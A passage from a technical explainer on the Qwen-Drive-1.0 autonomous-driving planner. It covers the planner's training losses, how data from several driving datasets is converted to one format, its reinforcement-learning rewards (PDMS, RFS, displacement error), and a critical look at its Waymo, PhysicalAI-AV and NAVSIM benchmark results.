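To estimate the size of the effect in a simple case, suppose the valid paths for a scene differ only in how far all 50 waypoints shift forwards or backwards together, and the shifts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre. Even a perfect network would then produce samples with a standard deviation of only about 0.35 metres. If the true standard deviation were five metres, that of the samples would be about 3.9 metres. Large differences, such as whether the car stops or goes, therefore remain, but small differences in speed mostly disappear. This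 could partly explain why the planner's six candidates lie so close together, in addition to the collapse that FlowR2A describes.

### Two penalties for uneven motion

A predicted path can be close to the recorded one at every waypoint and still be impossible to drive. Suppose the recorded car moves steadily and its waypoints, a tenth of a second apart, are at 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6 metres. A prediction of 1.4, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.8 metres is never more than 20 centimetres off. But its waypoints are 1.6, 1.0 and 1.8 metres apart, so the car would have to slow from 16 to 10 metres per second within a tenth of a second and then speed up to 18.

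The team adds two small terms to the loss to discourage such paths:

$$L_{plan} = L_{fm} + 0.0002\,L_{\Delta^1} + 0.00002\,L_{\Delta^2}$$

$L_{fm}$ is the squared velocity error from the worked example, taken over all coordinates. $L_{\Delta^1}$ compares the steps between neighbouring waypoints with those in the recording, and $L_{\Delta^2}$ compares the changes between consecutive steps, which correspond to acceleration. Both use the Huber penalty, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a single bad recording has less influence.

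Because both terms compare the prediction with the recording, they don't penalise hard braking when the human driver also braked hard. Their weights are tiny, and the team reports no run without them, so it is unknown how much they smooth the paths.

### Four sources of recorded driving

The stage 3 data consist of about 2.83 million samples from four public datasets. Each sample pairs one moment of a drive with the path the human driver took over the next five seconds.

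| Source | Recorded clips | Samples | Samples with a written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM and OpenScene | 2,500 | 890,000 | 78,000 (all from NAVSIM) |
| WOD-E2E (Waymo) | 2,000 | 557,000 | 142,000 |
| PAI-AV (NVIDIA) | 156,000 | 1,380,000 | 465,000 |

NAVSIM and OpenScene both come from the nuPlan recordings, but the team treats them as separate sources because the cars move differently in the two selections.

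PAI-AV provides about half of the samples but 97% of the clips. The team took about nine evenly spaced moments from each PAI-AV clip, compared with roughly 280 from each Waymo clip and 360 from each nuPlan clip. Neighbouring moments from the same drive are nearly identical, so PAI-AV provides far more than half of the variety in the data.

Around a quarter of the samples include a written reason for the manoeuvre, but the loss for every sample measures only the trajectory, so stage 3 doesn't train the model to write. The VLM is also frozen, so training on planning errors can't improve its image features. If the VLM doesn't detect a distant brake light, stage 3 training can't make that light available to the planner.

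### Bringing the paths into one format

The team converts every recorded path to the planner's format of ten waypoints per second. For NAVSIM and OpenScene, the nuPlan database already contains positions and headings at this rate. PAI-AV provides the car's motion for each clip, and the team resamples this motion to the same times.

Waymo's data need more work because they give future positions only four times per second and include no future headings. The team adds the car's current position at the start, fits a natural cubic spline through the points, and reads off a position every tenth of a second. The spline connects each pair of neighbouring points with its own cubic curve, and speed and acceleration don't jump where the curves meet.

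The spline also gives the velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ and the acceleration $(a_x, a_y)$ at each moment, from which the team calculates how fast the car is turning:

$$\dot\theta = \frac{v_x a_y - v_y a_x}{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$$

If a car is moving straight ahead at 10 metres per second and accelerating to the left at 2 metres per second squared, it turns left at 20/100 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. Adding up the turn over each time step, starting from a heading of zero, gives the heading at every waypoint.

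The formula becomes unreliable when the car is barely moving. At 0.1 metres per second, a sideways acceleration of only 0.05 metres per second squared, which could easily be measurement noise, would give a turning rate of 29 degrees per second. The team therefore sets the turning rate to zero at speeds below 0.3 metres per second.

A natural spline has zero acceleration at both ends by definition. If the car is already braking or turning, the converted path still starts with no braking or turning and catches up over the next few tenths of a second. The distortion is small, but it affects the part of the path a car would follow first.

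The team also found that Waymo's recorded past accelerations needed correcting by a factor of four. It then removed samples in which acceleration exceeded 9.8 metres per second squared or heading changed faster than 1.2 radians (69 degrees) per second. Ordinary driving stays well below both limits, so the filters should mainly remove recording errors.

### More data still helps

To measure how the amount of data affects accuracy, the team trained the Planning Expert on PAI-AV alone, using five training sets of 0.17 to 1.38 million samples. On the standard test split of 644 examples, the average displacement error over five seconds fell from 1.34 to 1.05 metres, and the error at the last waypoint fell from 4.18 to 3.24 metres. Both fell with every increase in data, and the team saw no clear sign of levelling off.

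The average error fell steadily as the amount of data grew. Eight times as much data reduced it by 22%, or about 8% for each doubling. If that rate continued, halving the remaining error would take nearly 400 times as much data.

The standard split overlaps with the public training data, so some of the improvement could come from training on more of the test drives. The team repeated the test on 700 moments from drives it had kept out of training. Errors were higher but followed the same trend, which suggests that most of the improvement doesn't come from the overlap.

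More data from other sources didn't have the same effect. The released SFT planner, which was also trained on nuPlan and Waymo recordings, has an error of 1.07 metres on the standard split, compared with a slightly lower 1.05 metres for the planner trained on PAI-AV alone. More of NVIDIA's own recordings would probably do more to improve planning on the roads in NVIDIA's dataset. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on 80,000 hours of driving, while the Qwen team used about 900 hours of PAI-AV clips.

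## How reinforcement learning adjusts the Planning Expert

Imitation gives the planner no direct penalty for a crash. Suppose the human driver passed a parked van with 20 centimetres to spare. A plan 30 centimetres further from the van and a plan 30 centimetres closer to it have the same squared error, but the closer one hits the van. Mixing four training datasets also makes imitation more likely to penalise an acceptable plan, because cars move differently in each and a normal plan in one can count as an error in another.

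In stage 4, the team trained the Planning Expert by reinforcement learning on groups of eight trajectories per scene, with rewards that included safety, progress and human preference. The vision encoder and the language model stayed frozen, as in stage 3.

### The two scores used as rewards

For scenes from NAVSIM, the main reward is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues defined in *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. A controller steers a simple model of the car along the plan for four seconds. The software then calculates five subscores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

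$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP (ego progress) divides the car's progress along the route by the progress that a rule-based planner could make safely.
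- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit something by keeping its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.

A plan that passes every check and has a progress score of 0.8 gets (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the car knocks over a traffic cone, the score halves to 0.46, and if it leaves the road, the score is zero. The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns that multiplying the average subscores does not give the average PDMS, because the formula combines them separately in each scene.

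PDMS needs the position and later movement of everything the car might hit. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E* that this is impractical for something like a flock of birds. They add that PDMS penalises leaving the road even when a driver might reasonably do so in an emergency. For Waymo's dataset of rare situations, they created the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which relies on human judgement instead.

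For each scene, trained raters chose three different five-second paths, including at least one acceptable path, and scored each path out of 10. They subtracted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or inefficient driving.

RFS compares the planned position with each rated path at three and five seconds. At three seconds, the plan may be up to 4 metres off along the road and 1 metre off to the side. At five seconds, the limits are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. These limits apply if the rated path starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, and they shrink to half for a car that is barely moving. Outside them, the score falls quickly:

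$$s = s_{rater} \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{lng}}{\tau_{lng}}, \frac{\Delta_{lat}}{\tau_{lat}}\right)$$

Here $s_{rater}$ is the human grade, $\Delta_{lng}$ and $\Delta_{lat}$ are the errors along and across the path, and $\tau_{lng}$ and $\tau_{lat}$ are the limits. RFS takes the best result among the three rated paths, averages over the two moments and raises any result below 4 to 4.

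Suppose the best match is a path with a grade of 9, and the plan is 5 metres too far ahead at three seconds and 6 metres too far ahead at five seconds. At three seconds, $m$ is 1.25 and the score is 9 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.1. At five seconds, the plan is within the limits, so it scores the full 9. The RFS is the average of the two scores, about 7.0.

RFS checks only two positions, so it doesn't directly penalise a collision after two seconds. It also gives many different plans the same score. Eight plans within the limits of the same rated path all get that path's grade, and eight terrible plans all get 4. Reinforcement learning needs differences in score, so the planner would learn nothing from RFS alone in scenes where every plan scores the same.

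### Why the planner needs random steps

Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would affect the error. This doesn't work with a collision check that jumps from 1 to 0. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by treating the score as a fixed number. Besides the score, it needs only the probability of each sampled trajectory and how the network's weights affect that probability.

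The Planning Expert's normal sampler does not provide these probabilities, because only its starting numbers are random and the same start always leads to the same path. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem for image generators that use flow matching. The method adds fresh noise at each step and adjusts the step so that, in theory, the distribution of partly finished images stays the same. The result of each step then follows a bell curve around a known centre, which makes its probability easy to calculate. It raised an image generator's accuracy on prompts about the number, colour and position of objects from 63% to 95%.

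The Qwen team adds noise only in the last three of the ten steps, which start at flow times 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The team argues that later steps weaken noise added earlier, and the arithmetic of the sampler supports this. If noise shifts the unfinished trajectory at flow time 0.8 and the network's predicted endpoint stays the same, the next step halves the shift because it covers half the remaining distance to the endpoint. The last step of the normal sampler lands exactly on the endpoint, which removes the rest. Noise from the first two random steps therefore affects the final path mainly by changing the network's prediction, while noise from the last step enters the path in full.

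*FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which describes a model for cleaning up speech recordings, also limits the noise to a few steps but uses early ones. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) instead keeps the sampler deterministic and varies the starting noise. The Qwen team published no comparison with either method.

### Noise that keeps the path smooth

Adding independent noise to every waypoint would make all eight plans impossible to drive. If waypoints 1.4 metres apart each moved forwards or backwards at random, typically by 1.7 metres, many would end up behind the previous one. Scoring such plans would give little information about which manoeuvre was best.

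The team instead builds the noise from six smooth cosine curves, called modes, that run along the whole path. In the standard set of such curves, the first shifts every waypoint by the same amount. The second moves the start and end in opposite directions, and the later ones add more bends. Each random step draws 18 numbers, which set the strength of the six modes for distance ahead, distance to the side and heading:

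$$\tau^{(k+1)} = \mu^{(k)} + 0.03\,\Phi Z_k$$

$\mu^{(k)}$ is the centre of the step, $\Phi$ contains the six modes and $Z_k$ holds the random numbers. The squared values of each mode add up to 1 over the 50 waypoints, so six modes share a total of 6 among 50. The typical noise at a waypoint is therefore

$$0.03 \times \sqrt{6/50} \approx 0.010$$

in the planner's scaled units. Multiplying by the scales of 165 and 25 metres gives about 1.7 metres along the road and 0.26 metres across it. With standard cosine modes, the gap between neighbouring waypoints typically changes by only a third of a metre, so most of the plans remain usable at normal speeds.

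These modes do not shrink to zero near the car, however. The same calculation gives forward noise of about 2.3 metres at the first waypoint, and no car could deviate that far from its course in the tenth of a second it has to get there. Much of the problem does not show up in NAVSIM's simulation, because the controller moves the modelled car from its real starting position and can follow the plan only approximately.

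Noise can also push an unfinished trajectory into a state that the planner rarely met in training. The team adds a small correction to pull it back:

$$\mu^{(k)} = \tau^{(k)} + 0.1\,v - \frac{0.03^2}{2} \cdot \frac{\tau^{(k)} - t\,\hat\tau_1}{(1-t)^2}$$

The first two terms are the normal step, with velocity $v$. At flow time $t$, the training states that lead to the predicted endpoint $\hat\tau_1$ are centred on $t\hat\tau_1$. The last term moves the trajectory slightly towards that centre, closing about 0.5% of the gap at flow time 0.7, 1.1% at 0.8 and 4.5% at 0.9.

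*Qwen-Drive-1.0* calls this correction approximate, because the formula assumes noise in all 150 numbers of the trajectory, while the actual noise varies in only 18 directions. The random sampler therefore does not exactly reproduce the original distribution.

The probability of a step now depends on its distance from the centre, measured in the 18 noise directions:

$$\log \pi = -\frac{1}{2 \times 0.03^2}\left\lVert \Phi^\top\left(\tau^{(k+1)} - \mu^{(k)}\right)\right\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

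Training moves the centre of each random step towards the result that the noise produced if the trajectory scores well, and away from it if the trajectory scores badly. The normal sampler adds no noise after the start, but its paths change too because it uses the same network.

### Comparing eight attempts at the same scene

For each scene, the frozen VLM generates eight reasons for a manoeuvre, and the Planning Expert produces one trajectory from each. All eight trajectories start from the same random numbers, so they differ only because of the reasons and the noise in the last three steps.

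Training then compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar R$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

The result is the group-relative advantage. To take an invented example, suppose four plans have a reward of 0.95, three have 0.85 and one leaves the road and has 0. The average is 0.794 and the standard deviation 0.304, which gives these advantages:

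| Reward | Number of plans | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | -2.6 |

The planner learns mostly from the failed eighth plan. The three plans that scored 0.85 are worse than the top four, yet training makes them slightly more likely. If the eighth plan had also scored 0.85, the advantages would be 1 for the top four and -1 for the rest. The advantages would be the same if the top four had scored 0.951 and the rest 0.950, so the method can amplify differences that don't matter on the road.

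Another difficulty is that PDMS multiplies its component scores, so any serious violation reduces the reward to zero. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such a reward gives sparse signals and can make training unstable. If all eight plans leave the road, they all score zero, even if one barely leaves it and another heads straight for a wall.

The written reasons also add some randomness. A plan may score badly because its reason included an unnecessary stop, but training still moves the planner away from the noise in that plan. Such errors should slow learning but cancel out over many scenes. The VLM cannot learn to write better reasons at this stage because it is frozen.

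The loss combines the advantages with the probabilities of the three random steps:

$$L_{rl} = -\frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{w=0}^{2} 0.6^{\,2-w}\, A_i \log \pi_{i,w}$$

The three steps have weights of 0.36, 0.6 and 1, so the last one, whose noise enters the path directly, counts most. Training uses each group of plans for a single update and then generates new ones. Many versions of this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reuse older samples and must correct for changes in the network since those samples were generated. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) shows that the correction factor is always 1 when every sample comes from the current network, so the Qwen team can leave it out.

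Liu and colleagues also penalised their image model for drifting from its original version. Without this penalty, training on human preferences made the model's images much less varied. The Qwen team's loss has no such penalty. Instead, the team's rewards keep the planner close to the recorded human path.

### What each dataset rewards

The team trained on all three sources together. Every reward includes the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions over five seconds:

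$$R_{NAVSIM} = \text{PDMS} + \frac{2\,(2 - \text{ADE})}{10}, \qquad R_{WOD} = \text{RFS} + 2\,(2 - \text{ADE})$$

The constant 2 inside the brackets has no effect on learning, because it adds the same amount to all eight rewards in a group.

| Source | Scenes | Main score | Cost of one metre of ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 15,000 | PDMS, from 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| WOD-E2E (Waymo) | 479 | RFS, from 4 to 10 | 2 |
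| PAI-AV (NVIDIA) | 15,000 | None | 1, plus extra penalties for errors in the first four seconds |

On NAVSIM, avoiding a crash can add up to one point to the reward, as much as reducing ADE by five metres. Extra progress adds much less. Suppose the human driver and the rule-based planner both cover 40 metres in four seconds, and the Qwen planner drives one metre per second slower. It loses about 0.05 points for progress and 0.51 for its distance from the recorded path. The displacement term therefore gives it about ten times as strong an incentive to match the human driver's speed as the progress term does. By the same arithmetic, driving faster than the human would almost never increase the reward.

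In the training reward, the team also changed the PDMS weights for progress, time to collision and comfort from the official 5, 5 and 2 to 6, 4 and 2, without giving a reason. This can reverse the ranking of two plans. For example, one plan might make full progress but fail the time-to-collision check, while a slower plan passes the check but makes only 20% progress. If both are comfortable and stay on the road without a collision, the slower plan has the higher official score, 0.67 to 0.58, but the faster plan scores higher in the PDMS part of the training reward, 0.67 to 0.60.

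The displacement term also weighs heavily in the reward on Waymo's scenes. The RFS of two plans can differ by at most six points, and a three-metre difference in ADE can cancel that out. A plan that follows a highly rated alternative to the recorded path can therefore receive a lower reward than a mediocre plan close to the recording. The team introduced reinforcement learning partly because a recording shows only one acceptable future, but this reward still strongly favours that future.

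PAI-AV provides no score for safety or human preference, so its reward consists only of displacement errors:

$$R_{PAI} = -\text{ADE}_{5} - 2.5\,\text{ADE}_{1} - \text{ADE}_{2} - 0.5\,\text{ADE}_{3} - 0.25\,\text{ADE}_{4} + \text{constant}$$

The small numbers give the length of each period in seconds. An error in the first second enters all five averages, while an error in the last second enters only one, so a one-metre error at a single waypoint counts about 17 times as much in the first second as in the fifth. The team chose this weighting because the car acts on the first part of a plan before it makes a new one. For these scenes, reinforcement learning remains close to imitation because it still rewards the planner for reproducing the recorded drive.

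### Testing the displacement term

The team trained versions with and without the shared displacement term. PAI-AV has only displacement rewards, so the comparison concerns the other two sources:

| Training scenes | Displacement term | NAVSIM (PDMS, out of 100) | Waymo validation (RFS) | Waymo validation (ADE over 5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM only | No | 90.4 | – | – |
| NAVSIM only | Yes | 90.8 | – | – |
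| All three sources | No | 90.6 | 8.68 | 2.24 m |
| All three sources | Yes | 90.7 | 8.45 | 1.27 m |

On NAVSIM, staying closer to the human path did not reduce the score, and training on all three sources gave almost the same result as training on NAVSIM alone. The differences are small enough that another training run might change the ranking.

On Waymo's validation scenes, the displacement term lowered RFS by 0.23 points but cut the average error by 43%. The team accepted the lower RFS because the term limits how far training for a higher rating moves the planner away from recorded driving.

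Both Waymo results come from the 479 scenes that the planner used for reinforcement learning. The fall in ADE shows that the planner learned the recorded paths for those scenes, and it may have memorised many of them. On Waymo's separate test scenes, reinforcement learning barely changed the error. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether the displacement term improves planning in new situations. Testing this would require test scores for both versions, which the team did not publish.

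### When the reward is also the test

NAVSIM's training and test scenes are separate, so the planner cannot raise its test score by memorising the answers. It can still learn habits that suit the scoring formula, and developers take advantage of this. Xu and colleagues compared two other driving models on Waymo's test and found that reinforcement learning improved results more when the reward was RFS than when it was ADE. They attribute this mainly to the match between reward and test, although the two models also had different training data.

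A higher score is good evidence of better driving only if the formula covers what matters. Zhu, Qu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of plans that differed in whether the car drove on the wrong side of the road (*When the Score Becomes the Target*, 2026). The wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but their average PDMS was practically the same as that of the other cars because the formula gives driving direction no weight.

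They also tested the two released Qwen planners and found a less visible problem. After reinforcement learning, the planned changes of speed became much rougher:

| Average peak on NAVSIM | Before RL | After RL | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned acceleration (m/s²) | 0.67 | 1.65 | 0.37 |
| Planned braking (m/s²) | 0.66 | 1.88 | 0.43 |
| Simulated acceleration (m/s²) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
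| Simulated braking (m/s²) | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

NAVSIM's controller smooths out most of this roughness before the software calculates the comfort score. When Zhu and colleagues evened out the speeds along each planned path, the largest speed changes fell by nearly half, but PDMS changed by only 0.0002 on a 0-to-1 scale. The reward therefore barely favoured smooth speeds. The training noise, which can move even the first waypoint by metres, may also have contributed to the roughness.

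The higher score also reflects some real improvement. The car left the drivable area less often, and the controller could follow the new plans slightly more closely. The Qwen planner also kept its direction steadier than ReCogDrive-2B, another driving model trained with a PDMS reward. ReCogDrive's heading jitter, a measure of how much the planned direction wavers, more than tripled after reinforcement learning, while Qwen's rose by about 15%. The displacement term and the smooth noise are plausible reasons for the difference, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

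The Qwen team's rewards all score a single plan from a recorded starting point, so a small sideways drift may barely lower the reward, even though a car that replans every half second could repeat the drift with each new plan. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) attributes the failure of a single-trajectory reward in closed-loop tests of another planner to this kind of repeated offset. That planner succeeded in 78.1% of runs after training with such a reward, and in 95.2% when training also updated the car's position and motion after each plan.

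Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve or worsen the Qwen planner's closed-loop performance, depending on how the simulator carries out its plans. The Qwen team warns against treating PDMS as a direct measure of interactive driving, and says further gains near the top of the scale may increasingly reflect adaptation to the scoring formula.

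## Results on recorded driving: Waymo, PhysicalAI-AV and NAVSIM

Reinforcement learning raised the planner's scores on two of the three recorded-driving tests and slightly worsened its result on the third. The team used the same weights for all three tests. The SFT results below come from runs in which the planner also received a written reason.

### Waymo's rare situations

WOD-E2E contains 4,021 drives of 20 seconds each, which Waymo selected because something unusual happens in them. In one search of 6.4 million miles of recordings, Xu and colleagues used automatic rules to pick out the most promising 0.1%. People then rejected about 70% of that, leaving 0.03% of the recordings. The scenes fall into 11 types, such as construction zones, sudden cut-ins and animals on the road.

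Waymo publishes only the first 12 seconds of each of the 1,505 test drives. A model can use images from eight cameras (the Qwen planner uses three), four seconds of past motion and a command to go straight, left or right. It has to predict the car's position at quarter-second intervals over the next five seconds. Waymo's server calculates the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which grades a plan by its closeness to three paths that people have rated. According to Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the final score is an average over the 11 scene types, and developers can submit only six times in 30 days. The submission limit makes it hard to tune a model to the hidden answers by trial and error.

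The raters could choose only from paths that a motion-prediction model had generated, usually fewer than a dozen per scene. A good plan that resembles none of the three rated paths gets the minimum score of 4. The task is also easier than real driving because Waymo told its raters to pick a frame in which the recorded car had already started to react. If the car was braking for a dog, the past motion given to the planner may include the start of that braking, so the planner could continue to brake without having detected the dog.

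On the test drives, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen planner's RFS from 7.78 to 7.91. MindVLA-U1, a vision-language-action model from earlier in 2026, went from 7.77 to 7.87. If the difference between two planners' scores has a standard deviation of one point across scenes, the average difference over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.03. The true standard error is somewhat higher because rare scene types count as much as common ones. The gain of 0.13 is therefore probably real, but the lead of 0.04 over MindVLA-U1 could be due to chance.

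### Why 8.45 is not better than human driving

On Waymo's 479 validation drives, the RL version scores 8.45, compared with a reference score of 8.13 for a human driver. The team used the ratings for these same drives as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the higher score doesn't show that the planner drives better than a person. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* acknowledges this and treats the test drives as better evidence.

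Other developers face the same problem because Waymo has published ratings only for the validation drives. Any developer who uses those ratings as a reward can no longer use the same drives as a fair test.

Most of the improvement appears to be specific to the practised scenes. Reinforcement learning added 0.50 points on the validation drives but 0.13 on the test drives, so only about a quarter of the gain carried over. The contrast is bigger for average displacement error (ADE) over five seconds, which fell from 2.31 to 1.27 metres on the validation drives but went from 2.65 to 2.67 metres on the test drives. The two errors are measured slightly differently, because Waymo calculates the test error from the highest-rated path and the Qwen team describes ADE as the distance from the recorded one. But before reinforcement learning, they differed by only a third of a metre.

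The Qwen team took the human reference from the 2025 paper on Poutine, another driving model. It is presumably the score of the recorded path, but Xu and colleagues say the recordings mix manual and autonomous driving, so Waymo's own software may have driven some of the "human" paths. The team gives no human reference for the test drives, where a comparison would be more informative.

### Rivals missing from the Waymo table

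The Qwen team claims the highest test score only among the methods it compared, which is accurate, but several stronger results were already public. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists Poutine at 7.986 and the planner RAP at 8.043. The Qwen team knew of both, since it took its human reference from the Poutine paper and included RAP in its validation table, but it left both out of its test table.

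DriveMA, published in May 2026, scored 8.060 with two billion parameters and 8.079 with four billion. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the 8.079 score among results on Waymo's hidden test set, so it isn't a validation score. That paper set a record of 8.135 in October with NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 by adjusting how strongly the model's reasoning guides each step of trajectory generation. In November, *NativeDrive* (2026) reported 7.86 without reinforcement learning, compared with 7.78 for the Qwen SFT version.

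| Model | Test RFS | In the Qwen team's test table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-SFT | 7.78 | Yes |
| NativeDrive, without RL | 7.86 | No (published later) |
| MindVLA-U1, with RL | 7.87 | Yes |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL | 7.91 | Yes |
| Poutine | 7.99 | No |
| RAP | 8.04 | No |
| DriveMA-2B | 8.06 | No |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.08 | No |
| Alpamayo-1.5 with adjusted guidance | 8.14 | No (published later) |

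According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, so the record may well change again.

DriveMA is the most useful rival to compare with Qwen-Drive because it also builds on Qwen3.5 but writes its path as text, with one waypoint per second. It uses only current images, from the same three forward directions as the Qwen planner. For the Waymo test, Zheng and colleagues trained the whole model to plan, using 77,000 planning samples. The Qwen team kept the VLM frozen and used 557,000 samples from Waymo alone.

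Most of DriveMA's lead over Qwen-Drive existed before reinforcement learning (RL). At that stage, DriveMA-2B scored 7.893, 0.11 above Qwen-Drive's SFT version. After RL, it led Qwen-Drive's RL version by 0.15. In DriveMA's own comparison, a version that wrote the path directly scored 7.741. Making the model name the manoeuvre first raised the score to 7.804, and adding earlier training on driving decisions raised it to 7.893.

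The comparison shows that text waypoints are not a major disadvantage on this benchmark, but too much else differs for it to be a controlled test of the two designs. RFS checks the position at three and five seconds and allows errors of several metres along the road, so the Planning Expert gains little from producing 50 precise waypoints.

### PhysicalAI-AV and the overlap with training data

In the PhysicalAI-AV test (PAI-AV), each model produces six candidate trajectories for a recorded moment, and the score is their distance from the path the car took. The test doesn't check for collisions. A model that waits where the recorded driver went ahead gets a large error, even if waiting was just as safe.

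The overlap mentioned earlier between the standard test and NVIDIA's public training data is a case of data leakage, which lets a model score well by remembering a drive instead of planning one. The Qwen team ran the rival models itself on both the standard test and the 700 moments from held-out drives. These are the errors over five seconds, in metres:

| Model | Standard test: average of six | Standard test: best of six | Held-out drives: average of six | Held-out drives: best of six |
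|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-SFT | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

On the standard test, the SFT version is almost level with Alpamayo-1.5. On the held-out drives, its average error is 16% higher than Alpamayo's.

Part of the increase could come from harder scenes. For DriveWAM and SimWAM, two planners built on video-generation models, the team published only three-second errors. DriveWAM's error was 3% higher on the held-out drives than on the standard test, and SimWAM's was 5% higher, compared with 14% for the Qwen SFT version. The held-out drives seem slightly harder for most models, but Qwen's much larger increase suggests that it had memorised some of the overlapping drives.

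Alpamayo-1.5 also has the advantage of far more training data. The Qwen team doesn't show that Alpamayo's training excluded the 700 held-out moments, although NVIDIA had good reason to leave out its own test drives.

Reinforcement learning slightly increased the average error on the held-out drives, by four centimetres. This is a little surprising, because the reward for the PAI-AV training scenes consisted entirely of displacement errors. The error probably rose because the same planner was also trained with rewards from NAVSIM and Waymo, which favoured different behaviour.

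### What the best of six candidates shows

The "best of six" columns show minADE, the error of whichever candidate came closest to the recorded path. Suppose the recorded driver waited for a gap at a junction. If all six candidates pull out and each has an error of 1.2 metres, the average and the minimum are both 1.2. If one candidate waits instead and has an error of 0.3 metres, the average falls to 1.05 and the minimum to 0.3.

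On the held-out drives, the best Qwen SFT candidate is only 0.12 metres closer to the driver's path than the average one (1.11 against 1.23). For Alpamayo-1.5, the difference is 0.57 metres (0.49 against 1.06). This matches the earlier three-second results. Alpamayo's six plans more often include a different speed or choice that matches the driver's.

A model can easily produce varied plans if they don't have to be good. DriveWAM's candidates have an average error of 0.69 metres over three seconds and a minimum of 0.38, so they are varied but usually poor. Alpamayo-1.5 is better than Qwen on both measures, so its variety doesn't come with less accurate plans.

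A low minADE doesn't help a car by itself, because the best of the six candidates is identified by comparing them all with what the driver did next. A car on the road would need another way to choose. But when a planner's candidates are nearly identical, even a perfect selection method can improve the result very little. This similarity also limits the Qwen planner on NAVSIM.

### NAVSIM

NAVSIM's test set has 12,146 scenes from the nuPlan recordings, according to *PlanWAM* (2026). The planner makes one plan for each scene, and the software simulates that plan to calculate the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). The score doesn't include traffic lights, so a car can run a red light without losing points if it stays clear of other traffic. A second version of the benchmark adds checks for traffic lights and driving direction, but the Qwen team reports results only for the first version.

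These scores can be compared with those of simple planners and the human driver. *DriveMind* (2026) reports 20.6 for driving on at constant speed and 65.6 for a small network that receives the car's own motion but no images. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 89.1 for a rule-based planner that is given the true positions of everything around it, and 94.8 for the human driver.

| Driver or planner | No collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
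|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 94.8 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL | 98.6 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.9 | 90.7 |
| ExploreVLA, with RL | 98.8 | 98.4 | 83.5 | 96.5 | 90.4 |
| EponaV2, with RL | 98.6 | 97.9 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| SpanVLA, with RL | 99.1 | 97.1 | 86.3 | 95.2 | 90.3 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-SFT | 98.4 | 96.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 88.2 |

Staying on the road probably contributed more to the 2.5-point gain from reinforcement learning than better progress did. The share of scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 3.4% to 1.8%, and because each of these scenes scores zero, avoiding them is worth about 1.5 points. The team suggests that reinforcement learning was particularly effective at making the planner drive less cautiously, and the progress score did rise by 2.4 points.

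The RL version leads its nearest rivals in the team's table by 0.3 points. About 40 scenes in which one planner leaves the road and the other drives normally would be enough to produce that gap.

As with the Waymo test, the table omits some higher scores. Zheng and colleagues list 91.2 for both DriveMA-4B and DiffusionDriveV2, and 93.8 for RAP. The Qwen team also writes that its SFT version outperforms the compared methods trained only by imitation, but the model card on Hugging Face gives 90.3 for an imitation-only version of SimWAM, against 88.2 for Qwen. Four people who worked on Qwen-Drive-1.0, including Zhou and Zhao, also developed SimWAM, which was released a few weeks earlier.

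SimWAM had one advantage, because its developers trained a separate model for each dataset. *SimWAM* (2026) describes 100 passes through the NAVSIM training data, using only front-camera images. The Qwen planner had to handle the driving habits in all its data sources with one set of weights, so a score within a few points of models trained on a single dataset is respectable.

A smaller problem is how developers choose their final settings. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that NAVSIM has no standard validation set, so developers should set aside some of the training drives for such choices. The Qwen team appears to have compared reward designs on the test scenes instead, since the chosen version has the same score, 90.7, as in the main results. This can inflate a final score, because the best variant may owe part of its lead to luck on those scenes. The effect here should be minor, because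 the four variants differed by at most 0.4 points and the team didn't choose the highest-scoring one.

### Scores above the human driver

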